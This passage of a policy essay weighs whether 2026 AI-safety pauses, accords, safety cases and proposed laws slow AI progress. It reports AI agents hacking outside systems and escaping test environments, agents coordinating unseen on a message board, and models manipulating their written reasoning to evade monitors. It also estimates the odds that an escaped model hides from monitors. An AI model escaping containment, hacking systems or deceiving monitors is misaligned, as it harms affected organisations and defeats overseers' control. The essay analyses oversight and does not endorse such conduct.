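Another measure, loss, suggests that progress has sped up far more. Loss is the average *L* in the formula for perplexity, and a lower loss means that a model predicts text better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used the records that OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to calculate that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, 25 days would bring as much progress as 175 days did before.

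That number is much too high as an estimate of the progress lost to the pauses. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning in the first pause, while METR measured the earlier phase, in which a model learns to predict text. If the second pause stopped that phase entirely for all 11 days, OpenAI would have lost 77 days of progress at the old rate. Even then, models need not become useful seven times faster when their prediction error falls seven times faster. METR's finding is still a good reason to measure a pause in lost progress as well as in days, because a week of delay in 2026 may have held back far more progress than a week in 2023.

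### Why nobody can see the pauses in the index

A one-point difference on the index is hard to detect. Suppose one extra point raises a model's score on a test from 50% to 52.5%. If the test has 200 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 3.5 percentage points. Combining many tests reduces this error, but the result still depends on which tests Epoch AI includes and how well they suit each model.

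Records also rise in jumps, because companies release finished models. When the record rises by five points after two months, nobody can tell whether, without a pause, it would have risen by six or come three weeks sooner. The record also reflects only the leading company's score. If OpenAI stopped and Anthropic didn't, the best score could keep rising just as fast, at least for a while.

Looking only at OpenAI helps a little. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 in mid-November, so OpenAI's best score rose by about five points in two and a half months, compared with about three at the earlier trend, even though the company had paused in between. But the new model may have relied on work from before the pause, and without the pause it might have arrived sooner or scored higher.

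Companies are also most likely to pause when progress is unusually fast, since that is when they discover dangerous new abilities. OpenAI gave "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason it had become more urgent to strengthen its safeguards. So impressive models would probably appear around the time of a pause even if the pause slowed research a good deal. Measuring the pause's effect properly would require comparing OpenAI's internal schedules from before July with what it later achieved, which an embedded evaluator could do but outsiders can't.

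The data are more useful for judging whether pausing made OpenAI fall behind its competitors. Anthropic took the record less than six weeks after OpenAI resumed training, and being overtaken is the main risk for a company that pauses alone. However, the gap was five points, and the pauses probably lowered OpenAI's score by only one or two. OpenAI also closed the gap within about a week. In this case, pausing alone for a few weeks does not seem to have done a leading company lasting harm.

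### Late releases and slower research since GPT-4

OpenAI's 2026 pauses stopped research directly. Most earlier evidence about whether safety work causes delays concerns releases rather than research, so people can easily exaggerate how much safety work has slowed AI.

GPT-4 is the best-known example. OpenAI finished the model's initial training in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than six months making the model safer. Microsoft had already been using GPT-4 in Bing since February. Between GPT-4's initial training and its release, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT with an older model, so the company's other work continued. Some of the safety work probably also made GPT-4 more useful. Without that work, OpenAI could certainly have sold GPT-4 earlier, but it is much less clear that its next model would have come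 earlier.

By 2025, OpenAI was allowing far less time for safety tests. The Financial Times reported that testers had six months for GPT-4, while some had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into the tests. Faster tests are not always worse, though, since testers can automate much of the work and learn from earlier models. The shorter tests brought releases forward but probably did little to speed up research, because work on the next model did not have to wait for testing to finish.

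In 2026 the companies began to hold models back again. OpenAI told the US government in August that it planned to delay Astra, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It began releasing the model about four weeks later. Nobody outside the company knows the original release date, so the actual delay could have been shorter or longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released some models to selected partners first. Anthropic kept its Model 2 from the public but used it in its own work.

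| Case | Effect on release | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 | About seven months from the end of initial training to the public launch | Unclear, since other work continued |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Earlier launches | Probably little |
| Astra and the first pause, 2026 | Delay of unknown length | Sharp fall in reinforcement learning, then a shift to other models |
| Anthropic's Model 2, 2026 | No public launch planned | Continued with the model's help |
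| Second pause, 2026 | Existing products unaffected | Most capable models stopped for up to 11 days |

Only the two pauses clearly interrupted frontier research for safety reasons, but others may follow. Kahn reports that in September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". OpenAI monitors models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki warned that this was becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or do complex tasks without writing any. If monitoring gets worse while models get more dangerous, later pauses could last much longer than two weeks.

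### Does preventing accidents save time?

Pachocki's forecast also supports the more hopeful argument that better safety work could let companies move faster, if they have to stop whenever they lose confidence in their control of a model. The attack on Hugging Face disrupted OpenAI's work for weeks, so perhaps the company would have saved time by monitoring its agents properly from the beginning.

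The monitoring figures allow a rough check of this. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a job needs, the same computers can do only 100/120 as much of that work, or one-sixth less. If monitoring covered half of OpenAI's research computing, the company would lose one-twelfth of its research, or about 30 days' worth a year. If it covered a tenth, the loss would be about six days.

OpenAI now has to do this monitoring anyway, so the fair comparison is between starting when it did and starting earlier. If OpenAI had monitored half its research from January 1, it would have lost about 17 days of work by July 20. The first pause lasted 14 days, but the disruption around it lasted longer. By this estimate, earlier monitoring would have taken about as much time as it saved if it had prevented only the first pause, and somewhat less time than it saved if it had also prevented the other delays.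 If it had covered a smaller share of research, it would clearly have saved time.

Closer monitoring might well have prevented the first pause. The agents had been leaving notes on their shared message board for months before the attack, and somebody reading their logs would probably have noticed. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely tracking what agents do was "101 of agent monitoring".

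The September incident is less encouraging. 千龙网 reports that this time the new monitoring worked, raising an alarm within 15 minutes that reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI still halted more of its work than the incident required, because the agent had got past a barrier the company had relied on. Good monitoring can reduce the harm from an incident without removing the need for a pause, and a careful company may stop more often because it detects more problems.

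A larger weakness in the argument is that an incident delays a company only if it decides to stop or somebody makes it stop. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed hacks by their AI models. Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, freezing the settings of some training environments and pausing nonessential training, according to 千龙网. A company that kept training would have lost no time. Prevention therefore saves the least time for companies that don't take incidents seriously, which are the ones that need it most.

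OpenAI stopped without a regulator's order. Altman said publicly in August that the field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". This is evidence that an unenforced norm can hold for a short time even when it sets back research. The evidence is weaker because the pause followed an embarrassing attack on another company, when OpenAI might have lost customers, staff and political support by continuing as before.

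### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless taxis show what can happen when a regulator has the power to make a company stop. Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, competed in San Francisco. Cruise received permission to charge for fully driverless rides there in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo did.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise then stopped its driverless trips nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with human safety drivers, but GM stopped funding the taxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion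 on it. Waymo had kept operating and was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week by late October 2024.

Cruise's earlier start in San Francisco was of little use after the accident. Extra months of work on how the car behaves after a collision would have been well worthwhile if they had prevented the dragging. Cases like this are the strongest support for the claim that safety work saves time, because one failure stopped the company for much longer than any plausible test would have.

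But the accident was only part of what stopped Cruise. The department also accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the company had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. If Cruise had been more candid, it might have kept its permits or recovered them sooner. GM also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding when it gave up on robotaxis.

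Waymo's success may not be due to caution either. It began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise existed, and has a very wealthy parent company. It has also had accidents and software recalls, and kept operating through them. People choose this pair of companies already knowing which one succeeded, and a single pair can't show how often careful companies succeed.

The comparison with AI has further limits. A car accident happens on a public street, with a victim and often a witness, while an AI company may be the only one that knows what its agents did. Cruise also needed a permit to operate, whereas OpenAI doesn't need one to train a model. Because California took away Cruise's permission to drive, the case is better evidence that regulators can slow a careless company down than that carelessness does so by itself.

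## The voluntary accord of September 2026 and the enforcement proposed since

AI developers face no regulator like the one that stopped Cruise, and President Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules. Instead, he and six technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, during OpenAI's second pause.

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text, which is only a page long. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to have:

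1. internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment, particularly around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed

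Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The companies acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The promise about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents of their own. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments to the White House by covering training as well as deployment. The earlier commitments mainly concerned models about to be released.

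The accord has no deadlines or penalties, and it gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release or a training run. The auditors report to the board committee, not to the public. Their task is also narrower than it sounds, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company intends its monitors to read a tenth of its agents' logs, and they do, an honest auditor would have to report that the monitoring works as intended, even if the agents had planned a break-in in the logs that went unread.

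Two weeks earlier, Gadinis (2026) had argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The accord provides for independent auditing, but the companies still write the standards.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Legally, it is a voluntary commitment like those of 2023. The administration preferred it that way. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

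A moral obligation can still affect what people do. Parts of the accord are easy to check, such as whether a company has an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Six competitors and suppliers also signed together, which gives each a little more reason to expect care from the others, as companies need in a stag hunt. It would be a real gain if the accord led xAI, which failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July, to hire a good auditor.

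The board committee might give the promise some legal force. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of the ice cream company Blue Bell for allegedly having no system to monitor food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Directors of an AI company who ignore a written warning could face a similar suit. But such suits are hard to win, and they protect shareholders rather than the people a model harms.

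The case against the phrase is that nobody can hold a company to it. Victims can't sue under the accord, and the public never sees the audits, so it can't shame a company over them. The president could pressure a company that broke its word, but he opposes the kind of rules that would make that pressure predictable. The accord also changes little for the more careful companies. OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators.

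On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people to raise the alarm, and the bigger problem was that no one had to act on their warnings. A board committee could help if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

The signatories disagree about how much they have settled. Amodei called the accord "a start", and so did Zuckerberg, in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement, in Basu's account. That fall, companies proposed several ways to go further:

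| Mechanism | Who checks | Who can stop the work | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company | Nothing specified |
| Embedded evaluators, so far | Outside researchers inside the company | The company | Evaluators can report it, within the terms of their access |
| OpenAI's safety cases | A colleague who argues against the case, senior leaders, a board committee and auditors | Any one of the senior reviewers | A pause, an investigation and published findings |
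| Amodei's proposed law | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Whoever Congress empowers | Penalties set by Congress, and liability for careless harm |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can see whether a company keeps its promise. Anthropic promised its evaluators access like an employee's, and Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work. Outsiders can affect the debate even without power over a company. A November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

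Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. The program OpenAI announced on November 16 is more limited. Staff from four outside organizations will examine some internal models and training processes, but they can't read the company's Slack messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, said that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

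OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to give assessors deeper access over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and one of OpenAI's managers said assessors would see the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims. A company has good reasons to protect its methods from people who may work with its rivals next year, but a confidentiality agreement would do that without letting managers know which employees have talked to assessors. The public learned about the nine-day test of GPT-4o from employees, and an assessor who could speak only to approved staff might never have heard of it.

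The bank supervisors whom Amodei takes as his model work permanently inside the largest US banks and have a legal right to see their records. Karpf is right that this depends on the law, but access and legal power are not always enough. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorized. In 2017, the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reviewed its own work and found that its examiners knew in 2010 of about 700 internal complaints but failed to follow them up properly.

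The Federal Reserve's next step against Wells Fargo is more encouraging for supporters of enforcement. In 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its management. The limit lasted until 2025. During those seven years the bank could keep serving customers but could not expand. Pacing would mean a similar limit for an AI company, and no embedded evaluator can impose one.

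### Safety cases before training

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that continuing is acceptably safe. Under an ordinary testing promise, the company continues unless somebody finds a danger.

On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for writing safety arguments for training runs, eight days after an agent disproved a central assumption of one of its own. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behavior that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), a case must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. The reviewers include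 a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

The dissent could matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of escaping its test environment during a run, and the monitors miss 10% of escapes. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5% chance of an unnoticed escape. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitors miss half of actual escapes, the risk is 2.5%, five times as high, even though the separate tests of each safeguard may have been accurate. The training team wants to continue and has little reason to look for a connection like this.

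The guidelines also provide for pausing training without a meeting. Training pauses automatically if staff don't respond to an urgent alert in time. OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause all training that relies on a safety case if someone finds a new flaw that could undermine it. The technical means to stop the models exist, but they are useful only if someone with authority is willing to use them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system behind the company's 35-second stop halts the models even if the system itself fails.

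All three reviewers work for OpenAI, and the company can change its guidelines. Board members and auditors can see the safety cases, which helps. One of the directors is now Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His presence is probably the best sign that OpenAI's internal oversight is serious, but he asked outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, a safety case that only insiders can read has limited value.

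### Amodei's five principles for a law

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The auditing and evaluators would resemble what the companies promised in the accord, but would be mandatory. This is the best answer to Karpf, because a company could not simply dismiss an evaluator it was legally required to admit.

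The speed limit is the more radical idea. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The following generations then take 8 months, 5.3 months, 3.6 months and so on, and six generations take about 33 months in all. If a law requires at least six months between generations, the six take 44 months. The limit changes nothing for the first 20 months, but it adds 11 months at the end, when models are most capable and people have the least time to understand each one.

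Real progress would be less regular, since chips and experiments also limit it. But the example explains why companies might accept a speed limit now and resent it later, as several of them did with their promises to pause. That is an argument for putting the limit into law early, though the law would be hard to write. Companies could call a large improvement an update instead of a new generation, so inspectors would need a measure of progress that doesn't depend on a company's labels.

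Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. Otherwise a company might comply and still ignore a danger that legislators had not thought of. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps toward following the principles voluntarily. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

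### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Altman and Brockman went further in one respect when they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. Under their plan, as described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on a limit that could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold.

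Altman and Brockman's proposal adds a shared standard, which voluntary promises have mostly lacked. If every company had to stop at the same point, a careful one would not fall behind by stopping there. OpenAI says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They wrote only that the threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

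Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who writes about learning technology, called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, *People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). He has a point, since a limit that can always move may never stop anyone. But building codes also change as engineers learn more, and inspectors can still stop builders from putting up unsafe houses by refusing approval. Whether OpenAI's thresholds would be real limits depends on whether someone other than the developer judges the safeguards.

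The proposed measure, perplexity, also has problems. OpenAI favors it as the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is useful for comparing two models on the same text, but it is a poor way to compare models with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predicted text better than people did, and those models were obviously not superintelligent. A company could also use reinforcement learning to make its model more dangerous while staying below a perplexity limit. The threshold would therefore need direct tests of what models can do and whether monitors can catch them doing it.

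### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Any shared limit must also comply with competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, even if it hopes its rivals will follow, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with them to slow down.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes Grok. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. That looks hard to prove from public statements alone, because several people can praise the same essay without making an agreement, and none of these leaders had specified a pace for AI development.

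A real agreement on pace would be more vulnerable under antitrust law, even if the companies made it for the sake of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful, a claim uncomfortably close to the argument for pacing.

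Antitrust law is strict because companies that can agree to hold back a dangerous technology can also agree to hold back one that is merely expensive for them. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would have reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled the case without a trial.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about most safety work, since a company can monitor its agents, publish its methods or pause its own training without anyone else's agreement. But his proposal of November 30 depends on companies agreeing to common limits, which makes Amodei's concern about antitrust law hard to avoid.

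The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which talks the government is unlikely to challenge. But neither guidance nor Trump's signature on the accord, in which competitors agree to meet regularly, would stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing. A statute would be much safer, because companies may lobby Congress together for a legal limit on their pace, and a company that slows down because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that want a slower pace a practical reason to ask for binding rules.

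### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Auditors and evaluators also need insiders who are willing to talk. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

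The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is more accurate, and both could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee deciding whether to mention a failed test to an outsider now knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an outsider. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced an assessment program in which some conversations with staff require the company's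 involvement.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but mainly when they report to the authorities or to people within the company, and a private evaluator such as METR is neither. A law that required embedded evaluators could close this gap by protecting anything an employee tells them in good faith, while requiring the evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. The company could still punish an employee who gave secrets to a competitor.

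### Congress after the midterms

By early December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier safety. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but notes it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

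Hearings and subpoenas, however, need no signature. A committee could ask each company that signed the accord to name its outside auditor, hand over the auditor's reports and explain what it did about them. This would give the accord some of the publicity it lacks. Lawmakers could also write the four layers into a bill, and the signatories would find it awkward to oppose that bill after endorsing the layers at the White House. But if the bill kept the phrase "operating as intended", companies would still choose their own standard.

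### What the United States and China have agreed

A US law would not bind Chinese developers, so supporters of pacing also look to talks between the two governments. The most concrete written result so far came from a summit in September 2026, after which the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the White House fact sheet about the channel, but it is one government's description of an understanding, not a treaty. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still talking about a warning system that the United States would propose.

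The results of the November meeting in Shenzhen were mostly stated in speech rather than in writing. Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

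The two countries have put a narrower version of that promise in writing before. After President Biden met Xi in November 2024, both governments published accounts saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easy to agree on because neither side had to accept inspectors or change its plans. Limits on frontier AI would be much harder to agree on, because each government would need to know what the other's companies were training. A hotline can help after an accident only if the country where it happened chooses to call.
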